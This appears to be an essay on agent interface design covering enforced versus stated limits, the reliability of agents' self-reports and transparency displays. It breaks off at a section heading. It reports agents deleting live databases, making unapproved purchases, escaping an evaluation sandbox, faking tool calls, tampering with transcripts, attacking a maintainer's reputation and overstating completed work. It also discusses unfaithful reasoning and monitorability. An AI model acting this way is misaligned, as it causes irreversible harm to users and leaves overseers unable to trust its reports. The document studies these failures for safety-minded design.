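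Users can also choose how much to delegate for each kind of task. Wang and colleagues found that the controls for limiting a tool in the incidents they studied were mostly all or nothing. For example, when one of its tools kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, the design company Figma switched the tool off. Yocco proposes an "autonomy dial" with four settings: the agent only points things out, proposes plans for review, prepares actions for final confirmation, or acts alone and reports afterwards. A user could let an agent schedule meetings alone but require confirmation before it sends email. However, the user has to predict which tasks are risky, set the dial for each, and remember the settings months later. Yocco offers the dial as design advice and reports no test of whether people set it well.

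Yue wanted the second of these settings for her inbox. She typed a sentence telling the agent to propose actions and let her review them before it did anything. If the software had stored this choice as a setting and refused every deletion she hadn't approved, compaction could not have erased her choice. A dial that only added the same sentence to the model's input would have failed in the same way.

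## Operational boundaries: what the agent may reach and do

An operational boundary is a limit on what an agent may reach or do. Summer Yue set one for her inbox, but it existed only as a sentence in the model's input. If her mail service had given the agent a login that could read messages but not delete them, the agent could not have removed any email, even after losing that sentence.

The word "can" may refer to four different things when applied to an agent. An agent's ability is whatever its tools, logins and keys let it do. Its permission is what someone entitled to decide has allowed. The user has a belief about what she delegated, and the agent has an interpretation of what its task includes, which other people can only infer from its actions. For example, an agent tidying a downloads folder might be able to change any file on the computer, have permission to change files in that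 folder, and treat deleting duplicates as part of tidying, while its user believes it will only move files.

An agent takes only those actions that it is able to take and that it treats as part of its task. An action surprises the user if she doesn't believe she delegated it, and it breaks a rule if it isn't permitted. An enforced limit makes the agent unable to take certain actions. A stated limit leaves the agent able to take them, so it works only if it changes what the agent treats as part of its task.

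The PocketOS agent could do more than it was permitted to do, because its key for managing domains could also delete the live database. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, misled a user about what it could do. It said that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. A boundary display should therefore come from the software's actual settings rather than the model's description of itself.

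Wang and colleagues count 261 boundary violations. These include cases where the user didn't know what the agent could reach and cases where the agent did more than the user asked, so the total doesn't show how often people misunderstand an agent's permissions.

### Eggs for $31.43

Geoffrey Fowler, the journalist who received the expensive eggs, describes what happened in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). He asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also signed in to his grocery delivery services so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

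Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service fees, a tip, a priority fee and a bag brought the total to $31.43.

Fowler thought he had asked Operator only to search, but it treated buying as part of the task. His remark about the final price might have justified opening a checkout page, but not placing the order. He also did not realize that signing in had let the agent use his cards.

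OpenAI's rule was that Operator should ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", wording that suggests this was not the only failure.

OpenAI also said in its launch announcement that it had trained Operator to hand the browser to the user for tasks that require payment details. Because the card was saved, the agent had no details to enter, so this second safeguard may never have been triggered. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's later agent mode asks permission before making a purchase or sending an email. If this check also depends on the model recognising a purchase, it can fail in the same way.

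A line such as "Signed in to Instacart; can buy with your saved card; told to ask first" would have corrected Fowler's belief before he left the room. He might then have removed the card or stayed to watch, though the line itself would not have stopped the purchase.

### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody is supposed to change a live system. SaaStr says the deleted data included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned empty results. Lemkin later recovered the data.

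The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Needing so many warnings was a sign that the limit wasn't holding. SaaStr also misjudged what the agent could reach, because it assumed that the app's preview and development versions used different databases when a single database served both testing and live customers.

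Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* adds that the separation began as a beta test and that Lemkin was to receive compensation. Replit's documentation now describes live and development databases as running on different infrastructure.

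Separating the databases limits where the agent can act, while a freeze limits when. An agent confined to the development database can still ignore a freeze and damage the code, but it can't erase customer records the same way. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The mode would do so only if the software withheld every tool for changing code or data and only the user could restore those tools.

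Lemkin afterwards advised people to be completely sure what data an agent can touch. This is sound advice, but his case shows that it is hard to follow. He could not have learned from anything he typed that the two databases were actually the same one, so the product needed to show him.

### An engineer's permissions

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, made the change that led to a disputed outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it chose to delete and recreate the whole environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. The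 engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The incident affected only one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one region, and no customer had enquired about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

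The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells such agents to its customers, which makes stories about outages unwelcome. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was removed before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

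Both accounts of the December outage can be true. The role was too broad, and Kiro, the agent that held it, deleted an environment. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done this by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. The access settings permitted the deletion, although a second person normally approved such changes at AWS. Wang and colleagues argue that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in a process as well as a set of permissions. Rules about who may approve a change assume that the person who holds the permission also makes the decision.

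Amazon adds that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Its statement doesn't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion, someone had changed the default, or the default failed. If the engineer approved the deletion, they knew about it beforehand and misjudged it. Otherwise, they may not have known about it until the service went down.

It would be safer to give an agent only those of its user's permissions that the task needs. To fix a bug in one service, the agent might need to edit code and run tests, but not delete the environment. But nobody knows exactly what a repair will need until someone has found the bug. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent has to stop and ask for more, and if it asks too often, people will be tempted to give it all their own permissions.

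### Setting limits, and seeing them

Software can enforce several kinds of limit. Products differ in what they show, but each kind lends itself to certain displays.

| Limit | What the software refuses | What a user can see before a run | What a user can see during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access scope | Operations that a login or key doesn't cover | A list of powers, if the service shows one when she connects the agent | Often nothing, until the service refuses a request |
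| Restricted environment | Anything outside a sealed-off part of a system | Which files, databases and connections are inside, if the product lists them | Refused attempts to reach outside, if the trace includes them |
| Folder or site list | Files or websites that aren't on the list | The whole list | The current file or address, to compare with the list |
| Spending limit | Payments above a set amount | The amount | The total so far, if the software keeps count |
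| Expiry | Any use of a permission after a set time | The end date | The time left |

Users may see an agent's access scope and still not know much about what it allows. "Manage your account" could cover both changing a domain name and deleting a database. A list of consequences, such as "Can delete live data and backups", would be more useful. Someone has to write a line for each permission a key grants, and the display for a key with forty permissions needs to list the destructive ones first.

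Restricted environments can have gaps. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that an agent got through one in OpenAI's network restrictions, and that the company then stopped the affected training run and paused similar work. Even "No internet access" is a claim about how someone configured the software, so it can be wrong. It is still a stronger claim than "Told not to use the internet", because the agent has to find a gap before it can break the limit.

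A list of folders or sites is the easiest kind of boundary to read, but it controls only where the agent goes, not what it does there. With Instacart on the list, Operator could compare prices or place an order. OpenAI did restrict Operator further on sensitive sites such as banks, where it stopped working unless the user was watching. Users could also write instructions for particular sites, and these look much like settings. But an instruction never to buy anything on Instacart would presumably have been text for the model to follow, not a limit enforced by the software.

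Whether a spending limit works depends on which figure the software checks. Suppose Fowler had set a limit of $20. A check on the listed price of the eggs, $13.19, would have let the order through, and so would a check on the total Operator reported, $19.68. Only a check on the amount charged to the card, $31.43, would have stopped the order. A limit on each payment also needs to be paired with a limit on total spending, since ten orders of $19 come to $190.

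Permissions that never expire can outlast their purpose. A key issued for an afternoon's work on domain names could still be used to damage a database a month later if it hasn't expired. But expiry doesn't remove data the agent has already copied. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot continued to return material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it was drawing on stored copies. An accurate display would have to show "Access ended; stored copies remain".

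These limits would not have helped much in another of the incidents. A volunteer who maintained a software project rejected a code change because an AI agent had written it. The agent, whose task was to contribute code, then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. An agent may have good reasons to search the web and publish text, and a site list can't express the rule that it shouldn't attack a volunteer's reputation.

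### Asking the model to stay within its scope

Enforced limits are too coarse to cover everything a user means, so developers also train models to stay within their tasks. OpenAI tested this after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *GPT-6 Astra* describes OpenAI's evaluation, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran different tests on the same model before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often models completed unsanctioned attacks on a simulated software supply chain (tampering with software that other people will install).

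| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned simulated attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The models rank in opposite order on the two tests. The tests used different tasks and counted different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a model that stays within its scope in one setting may not in another. In some of AISI's tests, Astra carried on after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and signs that the environment was a simulation may have influenced the model.

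A score of zero also has a margin of error. If a model crosses no limits in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, someone who started 200 independent runs would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of at least one crossing. The rate in daily use may be much lower, because ordinary tasks probably give a model less reason to cross a limit than tasks designed to be impossible, but a test result can't guarantee that the model will always follow an instruction.

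In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

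The same model had become better at finishing its tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. Working around an obstacle can be what the user wants or a breach of scope. A user wants the agent to find a way round a file name that is already taken, but to stop if a folder is locked because it belongs to a colleague. The cases differ in why the obstacle is there, but they may look alike to the agent because it receives an error message in both.

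In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had scored zero on OpenAI's own test of scope and 29.2 per cent on AISI's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, a document about a model's capabilities and risks, as saying that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those involving agents. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

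Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, so the company did not rely on the models' compliance alone during those training runs.

### Wording a limit accurately

A boundary display can make the same distinction for users by showing what stands behind each limit.

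| What stands behind the limit | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Software blocks the action by every route the designers know of | "Cannot send email from this account" |
| Software blocks one route | "Cannot send email through the Gmail connection, but can run programs that might" |
| The model is supposed to ask first | "Told to ask before buying; able to buy without asking" |
| The model has an instruction and nothing else | "Told not to change files; nothing blocks changes" |

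The second row matters because an agent that writes its own programs may have several ways to do the same thing. If the designer removes its delete tool but it can still run a command that empties a folder, a display that reads "Cannot delete files" is false.

When a limit depends on the model's compliance, the display can show only that the model received the instruction. It can remain accurate for a whole run if the software stores the instruction separately and adds it again whenever it shortens the conversation, which would have dealt with one of Yue's problems. But an agent can receive an instruction many times and still act against it, as Lemkin's did after eleven warnings.

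The display can report violations of some limits, for instance by comparing the files before and after a freeze. But software that recognises a forbidden action before it runs can usually block it, so designers tend to leave to the model the limits that software can't easily check. For example, no program can reliably tell a fair blog post about a volunteer from an unfair one. A user who needs certainty that the agent won't break such a limit has to withhold the means, for example by not giving it an account it can publish from.

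## Whether the agent's own account can be relied on

An agent that has tidied a downloads folder might tell its user, "I deleted thesis.docx because it was a duplicate." The surrounding software can confirm the deletion because it ran the command and logged the time. But it has no record of the reason, so the user has only the model's explanation.

### What the software records and what the model writes

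OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes a message format in which the application labels each message with its source, such as the user, the model or a tool. The model, however, generates the content of its own messages and the signal that it has finished and is handing back control. An interface that displays "Finished" whenever it receives that signal is repeating the model's claim, although the word looks like an independent measurement.

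The table sorts the content of the six interface elements in the same way, with a separate row for reasons.

| Element | What the software can record | What has to come from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The last tool call and its time; whether a program is running or an approval is pending | What the action is for; its judgement that the task is done |
| Plan | The version the user approved; actions waiting in a queue | The steps it intends to take |
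| Provenance | Pages opened; exact quotations; where a copied value first appeared | Which source it relied on for a conclusion |
| Completed actions | Commands and their results; files before and after | What the work amounts to |
| Controls | Which controls are active; whether a stop took effect | Almost nothing |
| Operational boundaries | Permissions; the text of the user's instructions | How it interprets the task |
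| Reasons | What the model had received before it acted | Why it acted |

An interface can base its display of controls and boundaries almost entirely on records, but not its display of a plan, because a plan describes what hasn't happened yet. Reasons depend most on the model. The software can sometimes rule a reason out. For example, if no tool call read or compared the two copies of the thesis, the agent can't have found that their contents matched. But a record that fits the stated reason also fits many others.

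### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model explains an action the same way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits what came before. If it deletes a file from a folder full of duplicates, "because it was a duplicate" fits, whether or not that is why it deleted the file.

A model's private reasoning, or chain of thought, is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation written afterwards, because the reasoning can influence the action. But under the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI shows users at most a summary of it, partly because the full text may break the company's rules and partly for competitive reasons.

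The full reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that adding a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question shifts the model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint. The paper suggests several ways this could happen. For example, the hint might lead the model into an argument it would otherwise have recognised as flawed, or it might bias many steps so slightly that no single sentence reveals its effect.

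### Changing one input

Researchers use such hints to test whether stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually influenced the answer. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, they first record the model's answer to a question. They then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option, which they choose at random. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option, and a second model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. A simple search for the word "professor" could mislead, because the reasoning might mention the hint only in a final check. The score is

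faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledge a hint in their reasoning when it changes their answer. If 40 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the score is 25 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the researchers found scores as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint.

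*Lie to Me* (2026) compared several families of models and found that they acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving broken rules. It also found that models often acknowledged hints in their reasoning but not in their visible answers. A user who reads only an agent's closing message may therefore learn less about what influenced the agent than one who can read its reasoning.

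It is disputed whether a low score means that the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A woman who says she took an umbrella because of the dark clouds, without mentioning the forecast, has given an incomplete explanation but not an invented one. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but the user of an agent may still need the omitted part. If an agent pays a deposit because of a request on a caterer's web page, "to secure the booking" may be true, but the user still doesn't learn who asked for the money.

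These tests use quiz questions, but the same method could work for agents. Before release, a developer could run the folder task 50 times with a file called "thesis copy.docx" and 50 times with the same file renamed "thesis old.docx". If the agent deletes the file in 5 of the first 50 runs and 40 of the second 50, the new name probably caused about 35 deletions. If the agent mentions the name in only 10 of its explanations for those 40 deletions, it left the name out of at least 25 explanations where the name made the difference. The test would show how often the agent's stated reasons omit an influence, but a user couldn't tell from it whether the reason on her screen is the real one.

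Developers also read models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and they call the ease of doing so monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a more capable model can have less revealing reasoning, so designers can't count on the problem disappearing as models improve. It doesn't show that Astra misleads ordinary users about its reasons, because OpenAI based the finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

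### Reports of work the agent did not do

False reports about actions are easier to establish than false reasons, because researchers can compare them with a record. *MCAIR* (2026) gives a simple definition. Let *e* be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and let *r* be 1 if its final report indicates that it completed the task and 0 if not. The report is unfaithful when

*e* < *r*

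If an agent fails and says so, *e* = *r* = 0 and its report counts as faithful. However, the definition treats a whole run as one claim, so it would also count a report as faithful if the agent completed its task but gave the wrong number of deleted files.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower claim, that agents had read the files they were supposed to review. The researchers gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could take in. The researchers planted defects in the files, then used the recorded tool calls to determine what each agent had read. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

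Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. A model then judged each agent's report of its coverage.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |
| Left files untouched and didn't disclose it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
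| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews and about 55 per cent of all runs. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, so an honest report does not mean the work was thorough. But their users at least knew that some files still needed checking.

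Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to cover more files. It didn't make their reports on incomplete reviews more honest, and for the Claude models, a larger share of those reports became misleading.

These rates probably don't apply to everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

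Agents also misreport real work, though at a lower rate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers with records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent), and 100 of those contained two or more. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

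Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 per cent of them, the agent had overstated what the work achieved. Agents rarely invented the work outright. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code to the wrong place and wrote "Done". Another ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered the output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean", although that line can appear even when the program has found errors.

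Correcting such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. These cases exclude false claims that no user noticed, which may do more harm. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected user-reported failures, found 679 cases (10.3 per cent) in which the agent misstated its own actions. In one example, which the paper paraphrases, a user discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files it had reported as finished.

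A structured status field doesn't solve the problem if the model fills it in. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks involving personal apps, agents signal completion with a database entry instead of a closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents that give explicit completion signals indicated success in 75.8 per cent of their failures on AppWorld. AI judges could barely detect these false reports of success because they took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Their best score was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

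Developers acknowledge in their system cards that an agent's account of its work can be unreliable. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and says in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from other agents without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

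### What developers require of their models

The 2025 Model Spec states that a model should be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially about anything the user might find surprising or consequential. The model should also account for the side effects of its actions. When there are many details, it should summarise the main points first and provide a fuller audit trail on request. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission, so an agent that knowingly hides the fact that it did not read a file breaks the rule even if it never claims to have reviewed everything.

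A company that builds a product on the model can override the honesty rule with explicit instructions. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells the model to deny knowing which model it is based on, and the model complies. Users therefore can't assume the honesty rule applies unchanged in every product.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made honesty and transparency one of its five central values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be transparent about what they do and don't know and disclose their assumptions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model comparing job offers, which may use a preference the person mentioned earlier if it shows that it has done so and lets them correct it. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*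 notes that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects moved from the highest level of authority to the user level, where explicit instructions can override it.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), relies more on character than on rules. In it, the company says it wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and to avoid deceptive actions.

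These documents describe the companies' goals. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec. In its own earlier compliance tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests covered only text conversations and did not yet include agents, whose reports on their own work matter most here.

### Relying on honesty or on records

One response is to train models until users can rely on what they write. One advantage is that the model can already explain any action in ordinary language, whereas software needs a separate way to describe each tool. Reasons also have to come from the model, so making it more honest improves explanations that records can't replace. Misleading reports are also more common in some models than in others. When their reviews were incomplete, Claude Opus 5 reported the gap 41 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 4 per cent.

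Training for honesty is difficult because the same training rewards success. If the program or person grading a model's work sees only a confident closing message, a false report can score as well as a true one. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. The training clearly wasn't enough for these tasks, but it may have had some effect, which nobody measured by testing the same models without it.

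Honesty also can't correct a mistake the model hasn't noticed, as when an agent mistook 15 years of photographs for an empty folder. And a model that learns to avoid false claims may become too cautious. Yang and colleagues describe a report that said an agent had added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, when one of the seven was unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error, but the user wouldn't have known that the other six worked.

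The other approach is to build displays from recorded facts, which don't depend on the model's honesty, and label the model's statements as its own. But developers have to build this recording for each tool and decide which facts to show, and an accurate record can still mislead users. In the failed pizza order, for example, the log listed an item that was missing from the cart. For the misplaced upload, such a display could have shown 225 passed tests and a successful upload, which might have made "Done" more convincing. The software would also have had to check whether the code had reached the place the user named.

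A transcript can serve as an independent record only if the agent can't write to it. During the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents expected a grader to inspect the transcripts of their runs, and experimented with tampering. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. Software can keep fake calls out of the record by logging each call where the tool runs.

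A program can also compare the model's claims with the record before the user reads them. Yang and colleagues built one using GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 2,356 claims. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60 per cent. Each check requires more computing, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

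Records are more reliable than the agent's account for any question they can settle, and the user shouldn't have to judge a model's honesty to find out whether a file still exists. More honest models would still help with what records can't settle, including the agent's assumptions, doubts and reasons. Software can also check the factual part of a reason, such as the claim that a deleted file was a duplicate. The display could read "Deleted thesis.docx at 14:02. Agent's stated reason: duplicate of thesis-final.docx. File comparison: contents differ." The user can see from the comparison that she should restore the file, even though it can't establish why the agent deleted it.

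## How much to show, and whether it helps

The display that reads "File comparison: contents differ" helps its user only if she reads it, understands that the agent deleted a version of her thesis she wanted, and restores the file while a copy still exists. The case for all six interface elements depends on a similar chain of three premises:

1. Users lose track of agents because they lack information.
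2. Showing them the information gives them an accurate picture of the run.
3. An accurate picture lets them act in time.

A display can fail at any of these points. Most of the relevant experiments come from older research on drones, robots and control rooms, and few test the whole chain.

### Missing information and unusable information

Operator's users lacked information when it froze without an error message, but half of the 14 participants in the study by Liang and colleagues lost track of an agent while watching it closely. Signal Path's *To Design Agent Interfaces, We Need a Vocabulary For Work* describes a similar problem in a programmer who runs three agents on three monitors. One agent builds a feature, one reviews her colleagues' code, and one makes hundreds of small edits to move a database. She can see every step, but she can't tell whether the work is on track or which agent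 most needs her attention. The essay describes her as "drowning in what she can see". It covers only one person and includes no measurements, but it matches what some users said about Manus's log.

The essay compares such a log to a junior colleague who lists everything he did yesterday at a team meeting. A senior colleague would instead name the goal, the decision she is weighing, the risk she is watching and what she needs from the others. The essay also argues that redesigning the screen won't be enough, because agent software mostly sends events such as "file edited" to the interface and has no standard place for facts such as "the next step is hard to reverse". Software can check for itself whether a deletion bypasses the trash, but it can't easily tell whether a code change has weakened a fragile part of the system.

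The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Users lose track because they lack answers to their questions, which can happen even when the relevant data is on the screen. Adding data can make the answers harder to find. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that more detail about an agent's execution can make its behaviour harder to understand.

### Measuring what people know

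Researchers usually test whether a display gives people an accurate picture by measuring their situation awareness. Endsley's 1995 theory divides this into three levels: perceiving what is happening in a system, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, the user of a folder-tidying agent might see thesis.docx on a list of duplicates (perception), realise that it is the backup she keeps on purpose (comprehension), and foresee that the agent will delete it in the next step (projection). She could read the list correctly and still miss the danger if she didn't realise that the file was her backup.

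A common way to measure situation awareness is to pause the task, hide the display and ask questions with known answers. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used this method with people who shared a space with a moving robot. At three set points, the researchers stopped the robot and blanked the participant's augmented-reality headset. The participant stood still and answered three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, based on what they had understood just before the pause.

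Hiding the display makes this partly a test of memory, which may be too strict for people using agents. A user doesn't need to remember how many files an agent has moved if they can look it up in five seconds. A fairer test would also ask the questions with the display visible and a time limit based on how quickly the user would have to act.

Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness, which is easier but less reliable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) mentions a study that used both methods. The questions asked during pauses showed that a more informative display helped, but the self-ratings showed no effect. The paper suggests that self-ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

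### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's levels of situation awareness into a model of what a military agent should show its operator.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for the folder agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Next: delete 14 duplicates" |
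| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Chosen because the file names match" |
| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success, and uncertainty | "Frees 2 GB; two files may differ in content" |

Unlike Endsley's levels, Chen and colleagues' levels don't have to build on one another, so an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less, so Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise whenever people see more of an agent's workings. An experiment therefore has to include cases in which the agent is wrong, and count both how often people reject bad advice and how often they accept good advice.

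Mercado and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Each participant completed a block of eight missions with each of three displays. In three missions per block, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the size of the improvements, from which the rates for the basic display can be calculated. The last column weights the two rates by the five good and three bad recommendations in each block.

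| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Correct decisions per eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | about 5.5 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | about 6.4 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 6.9 |

The fuller displays didn't slow participants' decisions or increase their workload. Telling participants what the agent was unsure of, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, mainly helped them reject bad plans.

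This is good evidence for showing reasons and doubts, but the conditions favoured the participants. The agent waited for a decision before anything happened, so acting in time was easy, and there were only two plans to compare. As Bhaskara notes, the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language model can give a false reason for a bad plan, and the experiment didn't test how well people would do then. Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one bad plan in five.

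Mercado's team measured decisions rather than situation awareness, which Selkowitz and colleagues tested by pausing a simulation and asking people about a robotic squad member. Adding predicted outcomes to the display improved people's answers about the robot's reasoning and what would happen next, but not about its current status. When the display also showed uncertainty, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Bhaskara takes this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people. That may be right, but results for the fullest display also didn't differ significantly from those for the best one, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra information did harm.

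Wright and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm. Their agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer bad recommendations. When it also said how old the report was, such as one hour, the improvement disappeared. The report's age was relevant, but people had no way to tell whether the fog had since cleared. An agent's display could cause a similar problem if it dated every fact without showing which ones were likely to be out of date.

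### Seventeen experiments

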